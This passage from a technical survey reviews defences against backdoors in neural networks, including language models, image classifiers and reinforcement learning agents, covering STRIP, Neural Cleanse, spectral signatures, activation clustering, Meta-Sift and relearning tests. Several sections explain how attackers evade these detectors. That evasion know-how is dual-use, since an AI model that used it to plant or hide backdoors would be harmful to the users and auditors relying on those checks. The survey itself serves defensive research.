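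Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models applied the rule correctly 86% to 94% of the time, and the defender's models did so 85% to 93% of the time. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacked models memorised most of their training examples, but on new examples both they and the defender's models performed at chance, about 50%.

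The hard part for a real defender is getting the labelled examples. Access to the weights doesn't directly provide them, but it can help. Kaneko used an existing method called Piccolo to search a backdoored model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by whether the model responded to it as the attacker intended. When the trigger consisted of one or two particular strings, these labels were as useful as the true ones. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed.

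### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out, and the user never asks for x + y directly. If each of the three calls has an 85% chance of being right, all three are right about 61% of the time. By repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error as unlikely as desired.

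The paper extends this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and to a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The defences need only queries to the suspect model, so they work even against a backdoor that nobody can detect. But the defender must know what kind of function the correct answers follow, and no such formula is available for telling birds from planes. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

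A simpler query-only defence, from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. It neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model useless on normal inputs.

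### STRIP: testing inputs as they arrive

STRIP also works by querying the network, and Gao and colleagues tested it on ordinary image classifiers. It relies on the fact that many triggers work on any image. The defender blends the incoming image with several clean ones and checks how the network labels the blends. A normal 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gets various labels. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the blends usually still contain the trigger, so the network keeps labelling them 7.

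The measure of variety is entropy. If yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for the nth of N blends, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

An input scores 0 if the network assigns all the probability to one class for each blend. With ten classes, the score is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, if the network always assigns them equal probability. STRIP flags inputs with low scores.

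To set the threshold, the defender scores clean inputs and chooses a value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, fall below. With the threshold set at 1%, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or the traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it missed none with a heart-shaped trigger and 1.85% with a small square. Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per image in most tests, but ten were enough for the traffic signs. Ten blends took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for classifying the image alone.

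STRIP worked against large triggers, triggers that were 90% transparent, and networks with ten triggers, one for each label. It is weaker against triggers that work only on images from certain classes, because blending in an image from another class can stop the trigger from working. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered and clean inputs still had different distributions of scores, but a defender would need known triggered inputs to use the difference. They conclude that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

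An attacker can also train the network to give random answers to blends that contain the trigger. In one experiment, this made the scores of triggered and clean images similar, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the scores of clean images rose above 3, far higher than normal, so a defender who knew what scores to expect would have noticed something wrong with the model.

### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing the trigger

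Neural Cleanse examines a trained model before anyone uses it, with some correctly labelled clean examples. It looks for the shortcut that a trigger creates. Making the model label pictures of every other class as "plane" normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but a small sticker is enough if "plane" is the attacker's target.

For each label t, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify everything as t. A candidate has a mask m, which gives the opacity of each pixel from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which gives the colours. Adding it to an image x produces

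x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The search looks for the m and Δ that minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁ over the clean images. The first term is the model's error when the desired answer is t, the second is the total size of the mask, and λ sets the balance between them.

The defender now has one candidate trigger per label and checks whether any is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the calculation, which uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). Suppose the triggers for five labels have sizes of 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median size is 90. The distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 10. The smallest trigger has an anomaly index of 70 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.7, where 1.4826 is a standard scaling constant. None of the other labels scores above 1.4.

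Gao and colleagues classify Neural Cleanse as black-box because it doesn't examine inner neurons, but its search for a trigger follows gradients, which the defender computes from the weights. Someone limited to queries would have to estimate the gradients from a very large number of outputs. The defender must also be able to change the model to repair it. Wang and colleagues either prune the neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates or retrain the model to ignore the trigger.

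Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small, working on nearly any input and targeting only a minority of labels. If many labels have triggers, a small trigger is no longer unusual. According to Gao and colleagues, the published results suggest that the method stops working on one face-recognition dataset when more than about 37% of the labels have their own triggers. The trigger must also be a fixed pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such reconstruction misses backdoors that respond to a change in the style of the whole image.

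The search can raise false alarms too. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that it can find an almost perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody attacked. On CIFAR-10, the one it found for planes looked like a plane, an error similar to the one ABS made with antlers. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

Some defenders need neither gradients nor a suspicious input. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) feed a fixed set of artificial images to a network and judge from its outputs whether it has a backdoor. They optimise these images on a collection of networks known to be clean or backdoored, so the test relies on new backdoors resembling those in the collection. The test can work because a backdoor may affect a network's outputs on strange inputs as well as triggered ones, but the 2022 theorem shows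 that a backdoor need not affect the outputs on strange inputs.

### What three kinds of user can do

Someone who trains a network on supplied data has the most options, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. They also generate the random numbers for training, which rules out the kind of tampering in the second theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. But many people only adapt a pre-trained network. As Abad and colleagues note, they usually can't inspect the original training data, so for that part of the model they are no better off than someone who downloads a trained network.

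A user who downloads weights and has a clean validation set can apply fine-pruning, search for triggers with ABS or Neural Cleanse, and run STRIP once the model is in use. All of these become less reliable if the "clean" data contain the trigger. CLP avoids that risk because it uses no data. Wang and colleagues observe that the user may have neither the original data nor another supplier, so replacing the model may be impossible.

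Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client who hired the trainer only for computing power could instead supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to decide how to train the model.

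Someone who rents access to a model through an interface can't apply any of the five defences in the table to that model. The user can still run STRIP if the service returns probabilities and they have some clean inputs to blend. This lets them reject suspicious inputs, but not repair the model. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words instead of blending images, but they didn't test this.

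Some services let customers fine-tune a model on their own data without letting them see inside the resulting model. Abad and colleagues point out that such a customer can only use the model as it is. The customer still has the fine-tuning data, and could train an open network on them and examine its activations for signs of poisoning. That might reveal poisoned examples in the data, but not a backdoor that was already in the provider's model.

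## When do the defences fail on ordinary classifiers?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that a network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Fine-pruning assumes that the defender's clean data contain no trigger, and that a backdoor doesn't return once removed. Researchers have broken each of these assumptions on ordinary image classifiers. So if a defence fails on a reinforcement learning agent, reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

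### Poisoned examples that look clean inside the network

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested six published attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that poisoned and clean representations formed separate groups in all six. To test whether this separation is unavoidable, the paper introduced two new attacks that weaken it, one using a faint overlay and the other small patches.

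Each attack used 150 mislabelled or altered images in the target class, about 3% of that class. The table shows the share of poisoned images each defence removed and, after the arrow, how often the attack still succeeded once the network was retrained.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 98.0% → 1.3% | 100% → 1.1% | 100% → 0.8% |
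| Faint overlay | 89.0% | 53.8% → 58.6% | 0% → 87.8% | 96.4% → 5.7% |
| Trigger varies by image (ISSBA) | 95.3% | 63.5% → 1.1% | 0% → 95.3% | 100% → 1.0% |
| Trigger varies by image (Dynamic) | 97.5% | 87.8% → 72.4% | 30.6% → 69.7% | 99.8% → 7.7% |
| Correct labels | 93.6% | 94.4% → 40.8% | 33.3% → 62.2% | 100% → 1.6% |
| One source class | 96.5% | 62.9% → 96.4% | 33.1% → 65.2% | 100% → 1.7% |
| New attack, overlay | 76.5% | 13.3% → 62.0% | 0% → 76.0% | 6.9% → 69.0% |
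| New attack, patches | 97.5% | 10.0% → 93.1% | 0% → 97.5% | 0% → 94.8% |

The last two rows show that separability is not guaranteed, even when the attacker controls only a little of the data. In the middle rows, both older methods failed against several attacks that were not designed to blur the separation, while SPECTRE caught nearly all the poison. In those cases, the representations contained the information needed to find the poison, but the 2018 methods didn't extract it.

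The new attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues used 1,000 poisoned images, because so many copies of a trigger make the network learn a strong signal for it anyway. The researchers could also still find some difference between the poisoned and clean groups by fitting the best possible boundary between them, but this required knowing which images were poisoned, which a defender does not know.

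The assumption failed more completely in an earlier test. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) used poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. For each of ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they added 100 of these to 800 clean images of the target class. The attack reduced average accuracy on triggered images from 98.7% to 43.7%. The researchers then applied spectral signatures to the target class, which they had identified for the defence, and it removed 135 images for each pair. These included none of the poisoned images in eight pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last.

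Removing 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. A count of zero therefore means that the poisoned images lay unusually close to the class average along the top singular vector. The training set-up probably contributed, because Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network. The earlier layers therefore could not learn to amplify the trigger, and spectral signatures rely on that amplification. The result is a warning for anyone who adapts a pre-trained network, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained from scratch.

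Some newer defences still rely on poisoned and clean examples being separable, but try to make this more reliable. In *BARBIE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) look for a more robust measure of separability than clusters or distances. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* creates the separation during training by steering poisoned and clean examples through different branches of the network. Against an attack designed to make their features alike, the defence reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 from 80.8% to 1.9%. However, that attack was not very stealthy, since it left the undefended network with a clean accuracy of only 75.6%, compared with 90.0% after the defence.

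### How clean must clean data be?

Some effective defences need a clean set less than 1% of the size of the training set, according to *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022). The purity of the clean set matters much more than its size. *META-SIFT* tested five defences that rely on trusted data by adding a few poisoned or mislabelled examples to the trusted set.

| Defence | Measure | Pure set | Contamination | Contaminated set |
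|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for traces of triggers in images | Poison found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.1% |
| MNTD, which classifies whole models as clean or backdoored | AUROC | 0.999 | 10 in 1,000 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, used to repair a model | Attack success | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU, which trains a model to ignore trigger-like patterns | Attack success | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
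| MW-Net, which trains on data with wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector far worse than guessing, which would find half the poisoned images. The two repair methods fail because they retrain the model on the trusted set, so the model relearns the backdoor from any poisoned examples in it. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more sensitive than Neural Cleanse because it adds its patterns to fewer images, which a few poisoned ones can then outweigh.

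They did not test fine-pruning. Eight triggered images in a thousand would probably change a neuron's average activation very little, so the pruning step might still work. The fine-tuning step would face the same problem as I-BAU.

Checking the data by hand doesn't solve this. Zeng and colleagues gave 48 workers from three data-labelling companies sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. When the attack changed both image and label, the workers missed about 11% of poisoned images and rejected 9% of clean ones. At those rates, they would accept roughly 830 images, of which about 11, or 1.3%, would be poisoned. That is more than the share that defeated I-BAU. When the attack left the labels correct, the workers missed over 86% of poisoned images, hardly better than chance.

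A method can be good at finding some poisoned examples but unable to certify that any particular example is clean. Zeng and colleagues selected the images with the lowest spectral outlier scores from a class that was one-third poisoned, and about 24% of the selected images were still poisoned.

Their own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data makes large errors on poisoned examples, because it has never learned the attacker's rule. It gives each training example zᵢ a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 and looks for the weights that maximise

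Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ*, zᵢ), where θ* minimises Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

Here L is the error and θ the model's weights. The second expression trains a model mainly on examples with high vᵢ, and the first measures its error on the rest. The best split puts clean examples on one side and poison on the other. Trying every split would take too long, so a small auxiliary network learns to assign each vᵢ from that example's error. Meta-Sift repeats this five times, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and keeps the examples in each class with the highest average vᵢ.

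Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 datasets poisoned in twelve ways, and none of the selected images was poisoned. I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.7% when it used 1,000 traffic signs that Meta-Sift had selected from a poisoned dataset. This was slightly lower than with the trusted set. With 1,000 signs picked at random from the same poisoned dataset, attack success stayed at 96.6%.

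Meta-Sift needs poison to be a minority in each class. It can reliably identify only about 5% of a dataset as clean, which is enough to repair a model but too little to train a good one from scratch. It also needs the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the trained model. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of hiding poisoned images from Meta-Sift, and both failed, but they leave open whether a better attack exists.

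### Relearning after removal

A low attack success rate shows that the trigger no longer works, but the network may retain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired image classifiers for five more epochs on 1,000 images. A few of these images had the trigger and were given the attacker's label, but there were fewer than 1% as many of them as had been used to plant the backdoor.

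Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from so few examples. Networks repaired with ANP, Wu and Wang's pruning method, regained an average attack success rate of about 82%, and those repaired with a recent fine-tuning method reached about 85%. The other repair methods also failed this test.

One repair did last. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored network on images with the real trigger and correct labels, and attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.1% to 1.3%. After the extra training, it was still only 2.2%. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, but the result shows that a lasting repair is possible without retraining the network from scratch.

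To find out what made the difference, the researchers mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired one, W₁:

W = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. For ordinary repairs, attack success typically passed 20% by the time the mixture was just over half backdoored. For the repair with the real trigger, it was still 2% or less at that point and rose only when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. Ordinary repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored network's weights, much as Liu and colleagues feared in 2018 when they suggested adding noise before fine-tuning.

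Min and colleagues' remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), uses reconstructed triggers in place of the real one. At each training step, it calculates the error of a network whose weights lie a short distance back towards the attacker's weights, W₀, and uses it to update the repaired network. Training then has to remove the backdoor from the nearby network too, which pushes the repair further from W₀. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, attack success was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after the extra training. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the figures were 1.6% and 7.5%, and clean accuracy fell by almost 5 points.

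An attacker can exploit relearning only if the user trains the repaired model on poisoned data again, which could happen if the user keeps collecting data from the same source. Min and colleagues also found that an attacker could revive many backdoors without further training by slightly altering the triggered inputs. This raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average, but attack success reached only 32% when the attacker had prepared for a different repair method from the one the defender used.

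Spectral signatures have an advantage over pruning because the defender deletes the poisoned examples and trains a new network, so no weights are left over from the old one. This helps only if the filter has removed enough of the poison.

### Backdoor or natural feature?

Even full access to the data and the network doesn't settle what should count as a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat. Nothing in the data shows whether an attacker added the hats or the cats were photographed wearing them.

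An attacker may not need to alter the data at all. When a network is trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set, adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the network classify the picture as "tennis ball". By most definitions, this would be a backdoor if someone had planted it.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean examples have separate representations, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. Jin (2023), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a network classify clean ones. Each defence fails when its assumption is false. A backdoor with correct labels can break Jin's assumption, because its poisoned images may still teach the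 network something useful about the class.

Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a yellow square. Let g(k) be the average output for the given label on images with the feature, after training on a dataset that contains exactly k other images with it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

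s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

This assumption follows from what the attacker wants. The network should not respond to the trigger as the attacker intends without poisoned examples, but it should with all p of them, so g(0) is low and g(p) is high. Adding examples must therefore raise the output steeply somewhere between 0 and p. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger first.

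Measuring strength takes a lot of computation. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, each usually containing half of the images, and estimated how much each training image affects the prediction for every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another's labels, and removed the images that appeared most often in these groups. The table shows the range of accuracy on triggered images after retraining, over four attacks of each kind. Accuracy on clean images was about 87% without a defence.

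| Defence | Attacks with wrong labels | Attacks with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| SPECTRE | 20% and 45% (two attacks) | 51–81% |
| Jin's method | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Strongest feature | 83–85% | 84–85% |

The new method was the most consistent, but Jin's method did slightly better in six of the eight cases and needs far fewer than 100,000 networks. SPECTRE did much worse than in the tests by Qi and colleagues, another sign that results depend heavily on the set-up.

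The strongest-feature assumption failed in one case, an attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Networks trained on random 50% subsets saw only about half of the poisoned images but still learned the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned image therefore made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. This measure separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when the subsets were cut to 30%. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender would not know this and would have to try several subset sizes, training a large collection of networks for each.

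Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems concern backdoors that are computationally infeasible to detect. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a pattern such as a cat in a hat is easy to find but it is hard to tell whether it is an attack.

### How researchers test defences

Many published results come from conditions that rarely test these assumptions. Of the 183 papers on defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and a faint overlay, both from 2017, and most attacks used mislabelled samples and visible triggers. About 58% of the defences were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. Only 9 papers measured how stealthy their attacks were, and about 5% reported the defence's running time.

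Researchers also use old defences as baselines. STRIP and fine-pruning are the second and third most popular, and the newest of the top five dates from 2021. A new defence can therefore look strong by beating fine-pruning on an attack that many other defences also stop.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four types of network and three image datasets. Some published results did not hold in these tests. Jin had reported attack success below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios, but the same method left attack success at 93.8% against BadNets on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, where it kept attack success at 1% or less and accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy after Meta-Sift averaged only about 12%.

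Spectral signatures also did badly on CIFAR-100. Average attack success after the defence was 41% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. The number of classes probably explains much of this. With 100 classes, each has only 500 training images, so poisoning 1% of the dataset is enough to fill about half of the target class with poisoned images. Spectral signatures failed at that proportion in Tamang's test on CIFAR-10. At 5%, more than four fifths of the class is poisoned, and the clean images become the outliers.

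Whether a defence fails also depends partly on chance. Abad and colleagues repeated one attack on CIFAR-100 ten times against each defence, and the attack's success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

The review's experiments are limited to 15 defences, all tested on images with their default settings. Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, but admit that using them probably underestimates several methods. The underestimate could be large for spectral signatures, given how much the settings mattered in Le and colleagues' tests on code models.

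## Do spectral signatures and activation clustering work on reinforcement learning data?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering have mostly not worked on reinforcement learning data in the tests published so far. In five papers from 2019 to 2025 that introduce attacks on agents, researchers tried one or both methods and found that they usually missed the backdoor. The researchers wanted to show that their own attacks are hard to detect, so they had little reason to adapt the defences carefully.

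Some of these failures occur because the defender lacks something the method requires, such as the poisoned data or a safe way to retrain. In others, the defender has the data but the method detects no difference between poisoned and clean activations. Better statistics might fix the second kind of failure, but not the first.

### An untrusted trainer or a tampered environment

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were among the first to plant backdoors in deep reinforcement learning agents. Their agents played Atari games, where each state is what the agent sees on the screen at one step. The researchers considered two situations.

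In one scenario, the client hands all the training to an outside trainer, who can change the states the agent sees, the actions it takes and the rewards it receives. In the other, the client trains the agent in an environment that an attacker built or tampered with. This attacker can change only states and rewards, and has to be more careful because the client can watch the training.

Both methods need the poisoned states. An outside trainer keeps those states and returns only the finished agent, so the client can't use either method, just as someone who downloads a classifier without its training data can't. A client who trains in a tampered environment receives every poisoned state and can save it. Kiourti and colleagues therefore conclude that the two methods apply only when the client trains in a tampered environment.

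Even there, the client has to arrange to save the states before training starts, because the training algorithm in *TrojDRL* updates the networks after every few steps and doesn't reuse the old states. One training run covers 80 million states.

A defender has better access to the training data when the agent learns offline, because the defender holds the whole dataset, including the poisoned samples, and can retrain on it without going back to an environment.

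### What replaces a class?

Both methods examine one class at a time. For an agent, the defender could group states by action instead of label, for example by collecting all the states in which the agent moved left. However, sharing an action is a much weaker sign that two inputs are alike than sharing a label.

An entry in the training record shows which action the policy took, perhaps while exploring at random, but nobody has marked that action as correct. Poisoned states also may not share one action. In *TrojDRL*, they occur in training with other actions as well as the attacker's, so grouping by recorded action scatters them. Grouping states by the action the trained agent would choose works better, because the agent chose the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

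That helps only if the attacker wants one particular action, and some attackers just want the agent to behave erratically. One such attack, on the game Crazy Climber, poisoned 80,000 states, and the agent took each action about 8,900 times, which spread the poison evenly over nine groups.

The lack of correct answers also makes retraining after filtering harder. An agent would normally have to return to the environment to learn, and Kiourti and colleagues point out that it might encounter new poisoned states there. Supervised training isn't available either, because it needs the right action for each state, and the defender has only the backdoored policy's action probabilities.

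This second objection may be too strong. A backdoored agent plays well on clean states, so a new network could learn to imitate it on the states that pass the filter. The new network would also learn the backdoor if the filter missed enough poisoned states. *TrojDRL* doesn't test this approach.

Exclusionary reclassification, the most reliable check in activation clustering, doesn't work here for the same reason. Two good policies can choose different actions in the same state, so if an agent trained without the suspect cluster chose other actions for the removed states, that would be little evidence of poisoning.

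The data also change while an online agent learns, with early states coming from nearly random play and later ones from skilled play. Gong and colleagues list this among the differences from supervised learning, which typically assumes that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The change adds variation within each action that is unrelated to poison.

Finally, an agent may choose the same action for different reasons. A Breakout player, who moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, may go left to meet a falling ball or to get into position for the next one. If the network represents these situations differently, the group splits even when it contains no poison.

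### The Breakout test

Kiourti and colleagues rejected spectral signatures for the reasons just described, without reporting a test, but they did try activation clustering on a Breakout agent. They had poisoned 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%), using a 3×3 pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger.

This was enough to plant a strong backdoor. With the trigger constantly on the screen, a normal agent survived an average of 723 steps before losing a life. An agent backdoored by an outside trainer survived 24 steps, and one backdoored through its environment survived 26.

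The researchers applied the original clustering method to the states in which the agent chose the attacker's action, but neither of the two clusters isolated the poisoned states. Their first explanation is that poisoned states, at one in 4,000, are too rare to form a cluster.

But the method also failed when 10% of the examples were poisoned, even though it had worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits at that rate. The agent seemed to choose the attacker's action on clean states for two different reasons. K-means split the clean states into two groups along those lines and put the poisoned states in with one of them. When the researchers set it to find three clusters, it put the poisoned states in their own cluster.

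At 10%, the method missed a signal that was present because it looked for the wrong number of groups. Chen and colleagues did not have this problem when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, because their network had largely stopped distinguishing the three, whereas the Breakout agent evidently did distinguish its two kinds of state.

Kiourti and colleagues add that they recognised the third cluster only because they knew which states were poisoned, and that a real defender couldn't recognise it. That seems a little pessimistic, because a defender can try several numbers of clusters and look at the images in each, as Chen and colleagues did with traffic signs. A cluster of Breakout screens with the same patch in the corner would be hard to overlook, though inspection would help less if the trigger were less visible.

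*TrojDRL* is also unclear about what the 10% refers to. The text describes it as a share of the training set, but the plot's caption describes it as a share of the clustered sample. If the caption is right, the researchers may have used the same agent and shown it more triggered states. The plot would then show how the agent represents the trigger, but not whether a defender could find 20,000 poisoned states among 80 million.

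### How far apart would the groups have to be?

The lemma behind spectral signatures guarantees separation if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the data. The guarantee requires a larger distance as ε shrinks, which suggests how hard it is to find so little poison.

For all the Breakout states together, ε = 20,000/80,000,000 = 0.00025. The squared distance must be at least 24,000σ², so the means must be at least about 155σ apart. Breakout has four actions. If the states are grouped by action, the agent uses each action equally often, and all the poison falls in one group, that group has 20,000 poisoned states among 20 million. The poisoned share rises to 0.001, and the required distance falls to about 77σ.

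The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances, as it did at about 4σ for the planes labelled as birds.

In practice, the variance the poison adds matters more. By the covariance formula, it is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², where ‖Δ‖ is the distance between the means. At a distance of 4σ, the planes added about 1.3σ². If triggered Breakout states were equally far from clean ones and made up 0.1% of their group, they would add only 0.016σ². The top singular vector would then almost certainly follow some ordinary variation in the game.

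The same formula explains why k-means struggles. Separating the poison from everything else reduces the total squared distance to the cluster averages, which k-means minimises, by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² per example. If the clean states form two equal groups at a distance D from each other, separating those reduces it by about D²/4. K-means therefore prefers to isolate the poison only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > D²/4

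The table applies these formulas to three shares of poison.

| Poison's share of the group | Distance that guarantees separation | Distance at which poison adds a variance of σ² | Distance at which k-means isolates the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7σ | 3.3σ | 1.7 × D |
| 0.1% | 77σ | 32σ | 16 × D |
| 0.025% | 155σ | 63σ | 32 × D |

When 10% of the data is poisoned, the poison displaces the natural split only if it is at least 1.7 times as far from the clean average as the two natural groups are from each other. That fits the Breakout result, where the poison formed a third cluster but didn't displace the natural split. At 0.1%, it would have to be 16 times as far. *TrojDRL* doesn't report the distances, but nothing in it suggests a gap that large, and a network can be almost certain of an action without such extreme activations.

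This difficulty comes from the small fraction of poisoned data and isn't specific to reinforcement learning. A classifier with one poisoned training image in a thousand would pose the same problem. Agents are more exposed to it because they train on so many states that even a tiny fraction amounts to thousands of poisoned examples.

### A controller without classes

Many agents choose actions from a continuous range. A driving agent, for example, may set its acceleration to any value within limits, so its actions don't fall into classes. Kiourti and colleagues expected such agents to need entirely new defences, but in *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) tested the existing ones on them.

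In a simulation, the agent controls one car among human drivers on a circular road. Without the agent, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, which it learns to smooth out. The trigger is a particular combination of the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between the two cars. When it occurs, the agent brakes or accelerates harmfully.

The researchers ran 80,000 genuine and 800 triggered samples through the network. They grouped the samples by whether the agent accelerated or slowed down, instead of by class. In every case they plotted, the spectral scores of the triggered samples fell within the range of the genuine ones. Clustering the activations of the second-to-last layer didn't separate the triggered samples from the genuine ones either.

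The silhouette score was 0.75 with poison and 0.74 without, so it doesn't reveal the attack. The clean score is also far above the threshold that Chen and colleagues suggested, and their rule would have flagged this agent's clean data as poisoned. Because the controller's normal behaviour already falls into two clear groups, even within one direction of acceleration, thresholds chosen for images of digits don't carry over to it.

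The defender had every sample, so the defences failed because the poisoned samples were too hard to distinguish from clean ones. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, though. Before planting the backdoor, the researchers selected a trigger close to genuine traffic data, using a distance that accounts for the spread of the data. For one attack, the trigger's distance was 15.5, while 99% of genuine samples were within 27. Attackers have hidden poison from the same defences on image classifiers by making the activations of triggered and clean inputs similar. A fairer test of reinforcement learning would also have included a conspicuous trigger.

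### Offline datasets

The largest test is by Gong and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of the data for four offline tasks. In three, a simulated robot (Hopper, Half-Cheetah or Walker2D) has to move forward as fast as possible, and in the fourth, Carla-Lane, a car has to stay in its lane. The researchers trained agents on each dataset with nine offline algorithms and repeated each detection test five times.

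The activation clustering test reduced the activations of the second-to-last layer to three dimensions, split them into two clusters with k-means, and flagged a cluster if it held less than 35% of the data. The spectral signatures test removed 1.2 times the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would not know.

The table shows averages over the nine algorithms. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

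| Task | Clustering: precision | Clustering: recall | Clustering: F1 | Spectral signatures: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.4% | 17.3% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5.1% | 12.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D | 18.7% | 35.9% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Carla-Lane | 39.4% | 49.5% | 0.42 | about 0.26 |

The last figure follows from the paper's average F1 of 0.34 across both methods on the driving task. Spectral signatures had a precision of 9.3%, 6.9% and 19.0% on the three robots.

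A tenth of the data was poisoned, so flagging examples at random would have a precision of 10%. Randomly flagging 1.2 times as many examples as were poisoned would give an F1 score of about 0.11. On average, both methods did no better than guessing on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. They did better on the other two tasks, but not well enough to clean a dataset.

The results varied widely between algorithms, which the averages don't show. On the driving data, clustering had a perfect F1 score for an agent trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the value of actions cautiously. It scored 0.94, 0.92 and 0.68 for three other agents, but 0.12 or less for the remaining five. All nine agents had learned from the same poisoned dataset, so whether clustering could detect the poison depended on how the network learned from it.

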